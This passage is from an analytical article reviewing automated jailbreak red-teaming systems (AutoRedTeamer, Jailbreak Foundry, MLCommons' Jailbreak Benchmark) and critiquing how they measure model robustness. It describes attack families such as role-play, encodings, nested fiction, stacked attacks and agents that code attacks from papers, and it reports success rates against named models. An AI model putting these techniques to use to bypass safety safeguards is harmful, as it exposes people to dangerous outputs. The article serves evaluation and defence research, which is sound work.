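The agent's reported success rate was 80% with no disguise, 100% with either of two persona-based disguises, and 75% with a simple encoding. Encoding did slightly worse than no disguise, although it is among the most widely published tricks.

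Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed catalog can cover every attack, since new ones keep appearing. Their agent can run complex methods that ROGUE could not reconstruct from a forum post, but someone must first write working code for each method.

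## AutoRedTeamer: turning research papers into attacks

AutoRedTeamer gives that coding job to a language model. Zhou and colleagues, from three American universities, Meta and the security company Virtue AI, designed it to find attacks in research papers and rebuild them without a human programmer. An attack rebuilt from a paper's description may differ from the original.

### From a search to working code

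An agent called the strategy proposer builds the library of attacks. It queries Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research, for the past year's papers on jailbreaking and collects their abstracts. A language model then scores each paper on how novel its method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the library, and its reported success. Papers that score below a threshold are dropped. Because reported success counts toward the score, an attack that did well against a weak model could outscore a more useful one tested on a harder target.

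The agent uses the remaining papers to write two kinds of proposal. Some copy a published method that works without access to the target model's internals. Others combine principles from several papers into a method found in none of them. In each proposal, the agent names the weakness to exploit, explains why the attack should work, and describes how to build and test it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, turns each proposal into a Python program. The agent tries the program on part of *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of 510 harmful requests. If the program succeeds on fewer than 30% of those it tries, the agent revises the code to fix errors or improve the design. Attacks that pass go into the library. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, runs the other parts of the system.

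A separate red-teaming agent uses the library to attack the target. For each harmful request, it picks an attack, applies it to the request and sends the result. If the target refuses, the agent applies another attack on top of the last one, so a single request can combine several attacks. A memory stores each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, the combinations that have worked, and similar requests from earlier in the run. The agent is instructed to favor attacks it has tried fewer than ten times, so it explores widely at first and relies more on proven combinations later.

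### Eight added attacks, or thirteen

Zhou and colleagues put four published attacks into the library themselves. In the main text they report that the agent added eight more, but their appendix lists thirteen, and they don't explain the difference.

| Who added them | Kind of attack | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Published | PAIR, ArtPrompt, a set of human-written jailbreaks, a universal prompt by Pliny | 4 |
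| Agent | Rewriting styles | Technical slang, reframing, role play, appeals to authority, wordplay, emotional appeals, hints to ignore limits, historical settings, dialect | 9 |
| Agent | Methods from cited papers | Few-shot examples, past tense | 2 |
| Agent | Described as novel | Cultural references, reasoning puzzles | 2 |

All thirteen attacks were new to the tool's library, but at most two were new to the public. The researchers labeled those two as new but describe no separate check for earlier publication. Both closely resemble earlier attacks. The reasoning puzzle hides a request in an encoding, much as ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of keyboard characters. The appendix describes the cultural-references attack partly as a move into new languages, and translating requests had already worked against GPT-4.

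Attacks that gave new information about a target are harder to count, because Zhou and colleagues report individual results for only three of the thirteen. On Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, cultural references succeeded on 48% of requests, few-shot examples on 42% and past tense on 31%. Only the few-shot attack has results on other models, with success rates of 38% on Mixtral 8x7B, 3% on GPT-4o and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning puzzle has no published success rate. Two of the four starting attacks did better on Llama than those three, with 63% for Pliny's prompt and 60% for PAIR.

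Zhou and colleagues also do not check the rebuilt attacks against the originals. Jailbreak Foundry later did this for thirty published attacks. The appendix says the few-shot attack chooses its examples using the target's output probabilities, which AutoRedTeamer is not supposed to have access to. The tool's version must therefore work differently, so its 42% is weak evidence about the published method.

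The cultural-references attack raises a similar doubt. The appendix prints its program, which is about 600 lines long and designed to nest references in three layers. But the program calls four functions that the listing doesn't define, three to prepare the layers and one to check them. The researchers may have trimmed the listing, or the program may inherit the functions from other code. If neither is true, every run hits an error and switches to a much simpler fallback, and the 48% is the fallback's result. The 30% test would not catch this, because it checks only whether the output gets past the target.

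The same program reports that it made no calls to a language model, although it makes several each time it runs. Unless another part of the system counts them, the memory will list the attack as free. The red-teaming agent is instructed to prioritize free attacks that it hasn't yet tried on a request, so such an error could affect which attacks the agent chooses as well as the reported cost.

### Results on four models

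Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Among the rivals was *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which starts without any human-designed strategies. It attacks a model repeatedly, and when one attempt scores better than another, a language model summarizes the difference as a strategy for later use. Another rival, TAP, works like PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once and abandons the weak ones. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

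| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's fixed prompt | 63 | 37 | 91 | 14 |
| PAIR | 60 | 53 | 81 | 4 |
| TAP | 60 | 66 | 88 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67 | 76 | 96 | 2 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 69 | 96 | 28 |

AutoRedTeamer was tested on four models, all now old. It clearly led on Llama and Claude, tied on Mixtral and lost to AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the only method with a nontrivial success rate on Claude. That overlooks Pliny's prompt, which achieved half the full system's success rate and could be copied by anyone from a public repository.

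The paper's abstract reports a 20% higher success rate on Llama with 46% less computation. The 46% figure matches the comparison with PAIR, which needed 26 model calls per request on Llama, compared with 14 for AutoRedTeamer. But AutoRedTeamer took longer, at almost four and a half hours for the whole test compared with just over an hour and a half for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo needed only eight calls per request, but it had used 60,000 calls to learn its strategies, while AutoRedTeamer used 82 to build its library. Which system uses the fewest calls overall therefore depends on how many requests the tester plans to run.

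Both systems may have been developed using some of the requests they were tested on. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for developing attacks and reserves the other 410 for evaluation. Zhou and colleagues don't say which requests they used to validate new attacks. In its original study, AutoDAN-Turbo learned on the same HarmBench requests that its developers used to test it. When they tried its strategies on requests from other collections, its success rate fell by less than four points, so the overlap probably didn't matter much in that study.

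AutoRedTeamer keeps updating its memory during the test, so by the last requests it has a record of which combinations have already worked on this target. The overall rate therefore averages early requests, when the agent has little or no experience of the target, with later ones, when it has a good deal. The rate would probably change with the number of requests.

### How much does retrieval add?

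The 19-point gap between Pliny's prompt and the full system on Llama may not come only from the up-to-date library, because AutoRedTeamer can also revise and retry, which a fixed prompt does not allow. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any best-of-many attack with the plain request repeated the same number of times, or with a stronger baseline that makes a random change on each try. Zhou and colleagues include neither comparison.

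They do report what happened on Llama when they removed part of the library:

- With all the attacks, the system succeeded on 82% of requests.
- With only the attacks that the agent had added, it succeeded on 78%.
- With only the human-developed attacks, it succeeded on 75%.

The agent gained 12 of the 19 points by choosing among older attacks, stacking them and trying again. The attacks it found added the other seven, or about 17 requests if this test used all 240. That is a small margin, given that ArtPrompt's success rate on the same model varies by eight points between tests: 32% in the main results, 39% in a test of defenses and 40% in a comparison of single attacks.

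The size of the gain also depends on which of two figures is correct. In discussing this test, Zhou and colleagues give the full system's rate as 86%, which would mean the added attacks raised it by 11 points. Three of their tables give 82%, so the 86% may be left over from an earlier draft. They posted the preprint in March 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026. They also published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same headline figures in the abstract.

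Even the seven points are not due to retrieval alone, because they include the effect of the two attacks described as novel, which the researchers never removed separately. The "human" side of the comparison also consists of published attacks, but people retrieved them. It is therefore fairer to say that the test compares an older collection with a larger one. The 78% is still impressive in one respect, because a library that the agent coded by itself did at least as well as one that experts had picked.

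The best combination on Llama is stronger evidence that combining attacks matters more than finding new ones in the literature. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations from the memory and ran each on HarmBench again. Pliny's prompt combined with ArtPrompt succeeded on 83% of requests, slightly more than the full system, and both attacks were in the library from the start. This pair was the best of many, so some of its lead over other combinations may be luck. Still, a tester who knew to combine these two public attacks could have skipped the literature search and got about the same result on this model.

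The hard part is choosing which attacks to combine. On GPT-4o, the system succeeded on 69% of requests with its memory, 43% without it and 12% when it chose attacks at random. Random choice did much worse than Pliny's prompt alone, which scored 37%. One likely reason is that a badly chosen second disguise can ruin a first one that would have worked. Memory accounts for 26 of the 32 points by which AutoRedTeamer beat Pliny's prompt on this model. A tool with an excellent library could still have a very low success rate if it used the library badly.

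AutoDAN-Turbo separately tested whether published strategies help an agent that already has its own. Its developers added seven human-designed strategies from academic papers partway through the learning process. In six of eight comparisons, the attack success rate rose by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The other two comparisons use a baseline of 73.8%, but the main results list that baseline as 83.8%. If the higher figure is right, the added strategies lowered the success rate in those two cases. On this evidence, retrieval helps a capable attacking agent a little.

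### The survivor effect

Patched attacks inflate a robustness score, as earlier sections showed. AutoRedTeamer's 30% test tends to remove them, but the pool that remains contains only attacks that have already worked on some model. This survivor effect makes the score depend on the filter as well as the target.

Suppose a tool retrieves ten published attacks. The target has been patched against six of them, which never work, and each of the other four works half the time. The attack success rate over all ten is 20%, and measured robustness is 80%. The tool then tries every attack on the target and discards those that succeed less than 30% of the time, which leaves only the four that still work. The attack success rate rises to 50% and measured robustness falls to 50%, although the target is as safe as before.

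Then the developer patches two of the four attacks. Robustness over the original ten rises from 80% to 90%, but the tool reruns its filter, drops the two newly patched attacks and reports 50% again. It would keep reporting 50% until the developer had patched every attack and none were left to score.

The filtered figure is a sensible measure of how often an attacker succeeds after finding out which attacks work, while the unfiltered figure measures how often an attacker succeeds by picking from the published attacks at random. The filtered figure becomes misleading when a tester uses it to track progress or compares it with an unfiltered figure for another model.

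The effect changes if the tool filters attacks on one model and tests another. Suppose the validation model also resists six of the ten attacks, but only two attacks work on both models. Over the full pool, each model has a robustness of 80%. After the filter, the validation model scores 50% and the target 75%, because two of the four remaining attacks fail on the target. The target looks much safer than the validation model, though the two are equally vulnerable over the full pool. The filter also removes two attacks that would have worked on the target.

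This problem predates chatbot jailbreaks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied tests of language understanding that had become too easy. They removed the questions that were easy for one model and gave the rest to 18 models. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking changed depending on which model was used as the filter, and the filtered tests were especially hard for models built on the same base as that model. A jailbreak filter also keeps the cases on which a model fails.

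It is unclear which model AutoRedTeamer used as its filter. The paper's pseudocode runs the 30% test on the target, but Zhou and colleagues report the same 82 preparation calls for all four targets, which suggests they built one library and used it for all of them. If so, at most one of the four models faced a pool of attacks selected for its own weaknesses, and the four success rates are not quite comparable.

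The 82 calls also suggest that the filter was noisy. Even if all of them went to testing the thirteen listed attacks, each attack got about six tries, and two successes would be enough to pass. An attack that really works 20% of the time would pass about a third of the time, and revising the code and trying again gives it more chances. The 82 may not include every trial call, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many requests the validation set contained.

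A 30% threshold can also be too strict. No single attack in the main results succeeded more than 14% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a filter run on that model would have rejected all of them, yet the full system reached 28% by combining attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the best combinations included rewriting styles that did poorly alone. Testing attacks one at a time is therefore likely to discard useful components, particularly against well-defended models.

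Training against the attacker makes the problem worse. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a similar system, in which GPT-4o extracted ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers to start off an attacking model. The attacker first succeeded 73% of the time against a model that already had defenses. Several rounds of training a defender against it cut the rate to 7%. When attacks succeed 7% of the time on average, few would pass a 30% filter. A report based only on those few would make the model look fragile and miss most of the improvement from training.

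AutoRedTeamer also selects for success in a mode where it writes its own harmful requests from the name of a risk, such as hate speech. When a request keeps failing, the system rewrites it or replaces it with one modeled on those that succeeded. Zhou and colleagues ran this mode on 314 risk categories and compared the results with AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-written requests for the same categories. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench. Some of the difference reflects better attacks, but some comes from replacing the requests that the model refused.

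None of this matters much if the purpose is to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, showing that a system can fail in a certain way without measuring how often. For that purpose, a tool should quickly drop attacks that don't work and spend its budget on those that do. To report a robustness score as well, the tester would need to keep the results of the rejected attacks and run the same unfiltered set on every model and every later version.

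## Jailbreak Foundry: thirty published attacks on ten models

AutoRedTeamer keeps a rebuilt attack if it succeeds often enough, whatever the original's success rate. Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a harder test by running each rebuilt attack under the original paper's conditions and comparing the two success rates. The team then ran thirty rebuilt attacks on ten models and kept the failures in the results, so every model faced the same pool.

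### From a paper to running code

According to the project's package page, the software can automatically search for jailbreak papers from the past two weeks, select text-only attacks that need no access to a model's internals, and build and test them.

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, where many papers put their templates, and writes a detailed plan that includes them. If the original authors published code, the planner uses it to settle whatever the paper leaves open.
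2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the plan into a program and fixes it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. One missing step or one changed default is enough for the auditor to send the program back with a list of faults.
4. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor accepts the program or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Eleven of the thirty attacks took five rounds, the most for any attack.
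5. The system runs the attack on the model, requests and settings from the original paper. If it falls more than ten points short of the published success rate, another agent gets one chance to find the cause and repair the code. The repaired version replaces the old one unless it does worse.

The coder and auditor are told to follow the plan and not to read the paper. If the planner misunderstands the method, the auditor will approve code that repeats the mistake, and only the comparison in the last step can reveal it.

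Building an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes, excluding the final comparison with the paper. Most of that time went on test runs. Because nobody has to code the attacks by hand, the delay before a published attack is tested depends mostly on how often somebody starts the search.

### How close the copies come

On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the original papers reported. The average is so small because high and low results cancel out. Ignoring direction, the mean gap is 5.7 points, and individual attacks range from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. (Three of the listed gaps do not match the success rates beside them. Correcting those makes the mean gap 5.9 points.)

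The 22 attacks for which the agents had the original code scored an average of 2.0 points above the published figures, while the eight for which they had only the paper averaged 4.5 points below. The extra repair also pushes the results upward, because it starts only when an attack scores too low. It cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean difference from the published figures across all thirty attacks would have been one or two points below zero.

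Jailbreak Foundry does not recheck a rebuilt attack that exceeds its published success rate. One version of an attack called SATA had a published success rate of 68% and reached 88% when rebuilt. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to retries and fewer malformed attempts. The stronger version is useful to a tester looking for weaknesses, but it is not quite the published attack.

Two different programs can both succeed 88% of the time, so a matching success rate does not prove that a rebuilt attack uses the same method as the original. The team therefore compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, scoring each on eight criteria such as control flow and stopping rules. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16, and the differences were in default settings and unused fallback code. For the other 26 attacks, the main evidence is the success rate and the auditor's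 approval. For three of the thirty attacks, people had judged the original results and GPT-4o judged the new ones, so even identical success rates would be hard to interpret.

### The same code on newer models

All thirty comparisons used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the papers had attacked those models. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the code works, but we can infer very little from it about whether the attacks still work on models people use now.

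Fang and colleagues ran all thirty attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged every answer. The average success rate was 29.5% on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, compared with 78.8% on the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o.

The average for GPT-5.1 conceals a range from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never worked. The team singles out three of those and three that did very well, shown here by the date of the paper:

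| Paper posted | Attack | Kind of attack | Rebuilt attack on the paper's own target | On GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepInception | Nested fiction | 42% (GPT-4) | 0% |
| December 2023 | TAP | Adaptive rewriting | 86% (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| October 2024 | AIR | Structured document, several turns | 100% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| June 2025 | AIM | Disguised text | 88% (GPT-4) | 0% |
| October 2025 | JAIL-CON-CVT | Disguised text | 78% (GPT-4o) | 90% |
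| October 2025 | JAIL-CON-CIT | Disguised text | 91% (GPT-4o) | 94% |

The two attacks from 2023 failed and the two from October 2025 did best, which looks like the effect of age. But AIM was only five months old when GPT-5.1 came out, and it failed completely. AIR had been public for more than a year and still succeeded on 78% of requests. These six are extreme cases, so they cannot establish a trend in either direction. They are enough to rule out a simple rule that old attacks fail and recent ones work. (TAP's zero is for TAP as published, and an adaptive method may do better with a stronger attacking model.)

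The kind of disguise explains some of the difference. On GPT-5.1, attacks that put the request into code, a database query or a structured document succeeded 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for those that encode or scramble it. But the first group contains only three attacks, and the second includes both AIM and JAIL-CON. It is also unclear why AIM fails. OpenAI may have trained against it, or GPT-5.1 may be better at detecting disguised requests.

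Fang and colleagues also conclude that the best way to search for a successful prompt depends on the target, but the reversal they found between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 comes from one paper's method, JAIL-CON. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers did better than attacks that generate many independent variants, by 71.5% to 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the independent variants did better, by 50.9% to 26.8%. Only five attacks generate independent variants, and two of them are the versions of JAIL-CON. The other three average 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the revising attacks, so the reversal is a poor basis for planning a testing budget.

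GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for download in 2025, has the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 9.13%. Half the attacks never worked on it. But Mousetrap, which has the model reconstruct a hidden request step by step, succeeded on 82% of requests, and RTS-Attack, which wraps the request in a crime report, succeeded on 51.1%. These two attacks account for nearly half of the model's average. JAIL-CON-CIT, the most successful attack on GPT-5.1, never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who chose a few attacks because they succeeded on one of these two models could have missed the other's worst weakness.

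### One set of results, two scores

An average over attacks describes someone who picks one of the thirty at random. A determined attacker would instead try another attack when the first one failed. Let J_ij be 1 if attack *j* succeeds on request *i* and 0 if it fails. For *n* requests and *m* attacks, the two success rates are

mean success = (sum of all J_ij) / (n × m)

any-success = (number of requests *i* with J_ij = 1 for at least one *j*) / n

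Suppose there are 100 requests. JAIL-CON-CIT gets GPT-5.1 to answer 94 of them, so the any-success rate is at least 94%, and it would be higher if any of the other 29 attacks succeeded on one of the remaining six. The same answers and the same judge therefore give a measured robustness of 70.5% by the mean and at most 6% by any-success.

GPT-OSS-120B looks about three times as hard to break as GPT-5.1 by mean success rate, but we don't know which is harder to break by any-success rate. That rate is at least 82% for GPT-OSS-120B and at least 94% for GPT-5.1, and either could be as high as 100%. Settling the order would require counting the requests that each model never answered.

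Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) made a similar count in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to an attacker. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of three models. When they took the best jailbreak for each request, the averages were 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.99 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the 37 did poorly on their own, so an average over all of them would have made the models look fairly safe.

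Adding patched attacks to the pool lowers a model's mean attack success rate but doesn't change its any-success rate. If a tool retrieved ten more published attacks and GPT-5.1 resisted them all, the mean success rate against it would fall from 29.5% to 22.1%, and its measured robustness would rise from 70.5% to 77.9%, with no change in the model. The mean also gives twice the weight to a paper that describes two variants of an attack, because each variant counts separately, as happens with JAIL-CON and several other attacks.

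An any-success score can only go up as the pool of attacks grows, so a score over thirty attacks is not comparable with one over ten. Any-success scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, independently each time, a model that resists all thirty attacks will still appear to have answered 45% of the requests. Some of the success also comes from trying thirty times, much as plain requests got through to Llama 2 when repeated.

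The thirty attacks also had unequal budgets. In the common test, Fang and colleagues kept the budget from each original paper, and PAIR and another adaptive attack, GTA, used far more text per request than most. The success rates therefore compare the methods as published, not with equal resources. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. On the small model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat DeepInception by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception won by 50 points. The researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

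Another option is to measure what a reliable jailbreak costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get dependable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Adding patched attacks to the pool would not make a model look safer by this measure, because only the cheapest working attack counts. But the measure is less useful for identifying which kinds of attack a developer needs to fix.

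### When bad code passes for robustness

A low success rate can mean that the target resists the attack or that the tester built it badly. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of faulty implementation by rebuilding five attacks twice, first from the paper alone and then with the original code as well. The mean success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3%. The papers had reported a mean of 77.0%.

Attacks that consist mostly of a template gained about five points or less from access to the published code. The largest gain, 48.6 points, was for GTA, which runs a long conversation based on game theory. The agents' version of GTA succeeded on every request against GPT-4o when they could consult the code, and on about 51% when they had only the paper. A tester using the paper-only version would have measured GPT-4o's robustness to this attack at about 49%, when it was zero.

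The missing details were mundane, such as default values, the exact message format, or when to retry. Authors leave these out of their papers because they seem unimportant, and many appear only in the code.

The 19.8-point average probably overstates the typical benefit of having the code. The team chose the five attacks partly because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the published results by the most, and both versions of SATA are among them. Those rebuilt versions used the code, so the comparison covers cases where having it had already gone well. (The five listed gains average 20.8 points, not 19.8.) Still, the eight attacks rebuilt from a paper alone fell short of their published results by 4.5 points on average, so the problem is not limited to the five.

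The choice of language model for the planner can matter as much as the missing code. When Kimi K2.5 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as planner, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, far below the 94% it reached with no planner. The same replacement lowered the success rate of ReNeLLM, a simpler attack, by 18 points and made no real difference to a third attack. These are single runs of three attacks, so the exact figures could easily change. But the 54-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the target was the same.

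Jailbreak Foundry has some protection against this kind of mistake. Programmers often have code continue with a default value when a call to a language model fails, and an attack that does so may send the target nonsense. The coder's instructions forbid this and require the error to stop the attempt. The system then leaves that request out of the success rate instead of counting it as a refusal. This catches only failures that produce an error, and GTA's weaker versions ran without one.

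A better check is whether the same code works on another model. Each of the thirty attacks succeeded on at least 50% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so none is simply broken, and the zeros on GPT-5.1 are mostly due to the model rather than the code. AIM, for example, had no published code, and its reproduction scored six points below the paper's result, but it still succeeded on 88% of requests against GPT-4. A moderate fault could still matter on a well-defended model, where an attack may work only if every detail is right.

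Most retrieved jailbreaks come with less information than these thirty. A forum post rarely gives a success rate to compare the rebuilt version with, so the main check is a trial on an old, weak model. Attacks that fail this trial are best reported separately as untested, since dropping them would bring back the survivor effect.

### Copying a lenient judge

Matching a paper's result is a good sign only if the result was sound. Suppose a paper reports a 94% attack success rate because its judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. A perfect reproduction with the same judge will also score 94%, and the match will make the inflated figure look more credible.

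Published success rates and automatic judges can both overstate how well a jailbreak works. A 2023 paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent, and none gave usable instructions for making explosives, the original paper's example. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared the ratings with those of automatic judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did. Two judges that asked a language model a general question about harm scored them 0.15 and 0.21 higher.

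Their own judge, StrongREJECT, was only 0.01 too high. It gives a refusal zero, and otherwise averages two ratings:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but contains nothing useful scores 0, as a refusal does.

The older judges were wrong so often partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so a jailbreak could only affect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at getting safer models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A judge that scores only compliance will therefore tend to give the highest scores to the jailbreaks that damage answers most.

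A lenient judge does limited harm, though, when the goal is to check that the new program behaves like the old one. That comparison requires the same judge on both sides, even a poor one, because switching to a stricter judge would make it impossible to tell a coding error from a change in scoring. The main risk is that a very lenient judge passes nearly everything, so a broken copy could match the original too.

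GPT-4o scores all thirty attacks in the common test, replacing each paper's own judge. That removes one source of unfairness between attacks, but GPT-4o may not be a strict judge. AdvBench is not ideal either. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions and that others make little sense, which makes it harder to say what a useful answer would be.

Nguyen and colleagues found that judges are more lenient toward some attacks than others, so GPT-4o's scoring could distort the ranking of attacks as well as inflate the percentages. They ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers by several methods. Translating requests into languages with little text online ranked first, at 96.0%, when answers were scored by searching for refusal phrases, and last, at 2.7%, when a language model scored them using StrongREJECT's instructions.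 In a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. Which method was stricter depended on the attack. A trained classifier gave the fiction-based attack DeepInception zero on all three models, while the StrongREJECT-style judge gave it 37.3%. The team had no human ratings to show which judge was right, but at least one of them must be treating fiction very differently from other answers.

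If the judge is lenient, a zero in the common test is therefore fairly safe evidence that the attack failed. DeepInception's zero on GPT-5.1 needs slightly more caution, given the classifier's result, though a GPT-4 judge readily found successes when the rebuilt attack ran on GPT-4. The 94% for JAIL-CON-CIT is less certain. The attack disguises the request and has the model untangle it, and Souly and colleagues found that unusual encodings in particular often seemed to make answers worse. If many of the answers were garbled, GPT-5.1's true any-success rate could be well below 94%. Jailbreak Foundry saves the individual answers, so anyone who has them could check this by rescoring them with StrongREJECT, without rerunning the attacks.

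## MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark 1.0: known attacks, withheld from the public

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, released its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. It does not reveal the benchmark's attacks, whereas the thirty in Jailbreak Foundry all come from published papers that anyone can look up. People, rather than a retrieving agent, chose the MLCommons attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. In their description of the benchmark, Maple and colleagues state that it tests known classes of jailbreak and that MLCommons develops no new ones. A good score therefore means, at most, that a model resists attacks already in circulation.

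### From 12,000 requests to 264

The harmful requests come from the public practice set of AILuminate, MLCommons' older safety benchmark. The team sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 for each of eleven hazards, which range from violent crime to defamation. Two reviewers then picked 24 per hazard, or 264 in total, preferring short, direct requests that would fit into many different attacks.

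The team chose attacks using a public taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks into eight categories by how they work. It implemented twelve, with at least one from each category. The judge could not handle one of them, the only attack in its category, so the results cover eleven attacks in seven categories.

Most attacks have adjustable settings. The team tried different settings on about 15 other requests and three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. This is milder than AutoRedTeamer's filter because it picks the best version of each attack instead of discarding attacks that fail. But one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also a target, and it had helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the test. They warn that Qwen may look less resilient than it is, though not by enough to change its grade.

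The targets are eight models with downloadable weights, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three of them have at most 31 billion parameters. MLCommons left out closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid such tests. Every attack is a single message, which is a serious limitation for some models. When Cisco tested 15 models with both single-message and multi-turn attacks, the success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with one message to 73% over several turns.

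### The Resilience Gap

Each model receives the requests in plain form and again inside the attacks. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the two rates of safe answers:

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

Across all models and hazards, 11.08% of answers were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one, so the attacks made the models less safe by 7.57 percentage points overall. This gap is negative for a model that gives fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

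A model's Resilience Gap can grow even when the model becomes safer, so the gap alone doesn't measure robustness. Suppose a developer trains a model on AILuminate's public practice set, and its unsafe-answer rate on plain requests falls from 11% to 5%. If its rate under attack stays at 19%, the gap grows from 8 points to 14. MLCommons avoids this problem by basing its grades for jailbreak resistance on the unsafe-answer rate under attack.

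The results for individual hazards show a similar pattern:

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
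| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps are largest for hazards where models almost always refuse a plain request, so an attack has the most refusals to overcome. The rates for plain requests are based on few answers. For violent crimes, 24 requests to each of eight models gave 192 answers, of which three (1.56%) were unsafe.

The overall average also combines very different attacks and models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for four other categories, including encoding, were between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have an average gap of about zero.

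### Three models that did better under attack

Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, three of the larger models, had negative gaps. Another large model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a gap of only 3.3 points, though its resistance in Jailbreak Foundry varied enormously from attack to attack. Some of these results may be due to chance. Each model answered 264 plain requests, and if 11% of the answers are unsafe, the margin of error on that rate is nearly four points either way.

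There is weak evidence of the same pattern elsewhere. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored models on refusing plain harmful requests and on resisting known jailbreaks. Kimi K2.6 scored 98.1 and 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84.4 and 93.5. The two tests used different requests, so the differences may have nothing to do with the jailbreaks.

A negative gap does not show that a model is hard to break. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but an unmodified public jailbreak written for its predecessor succeeded 100% of the time. The jailbreak needs access only to the user's message, the same access MLCommons gives its attackers.

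An average over eleven attacks can hide one that always works. Suppose one attack gets unsafe answers to every request and the other ten get none. With equal weights, the model's unsafe-answer rate under attack is 9.1%. If the model gives unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests, its gap (the rate under attack minus the plain rate) is about −2 points.

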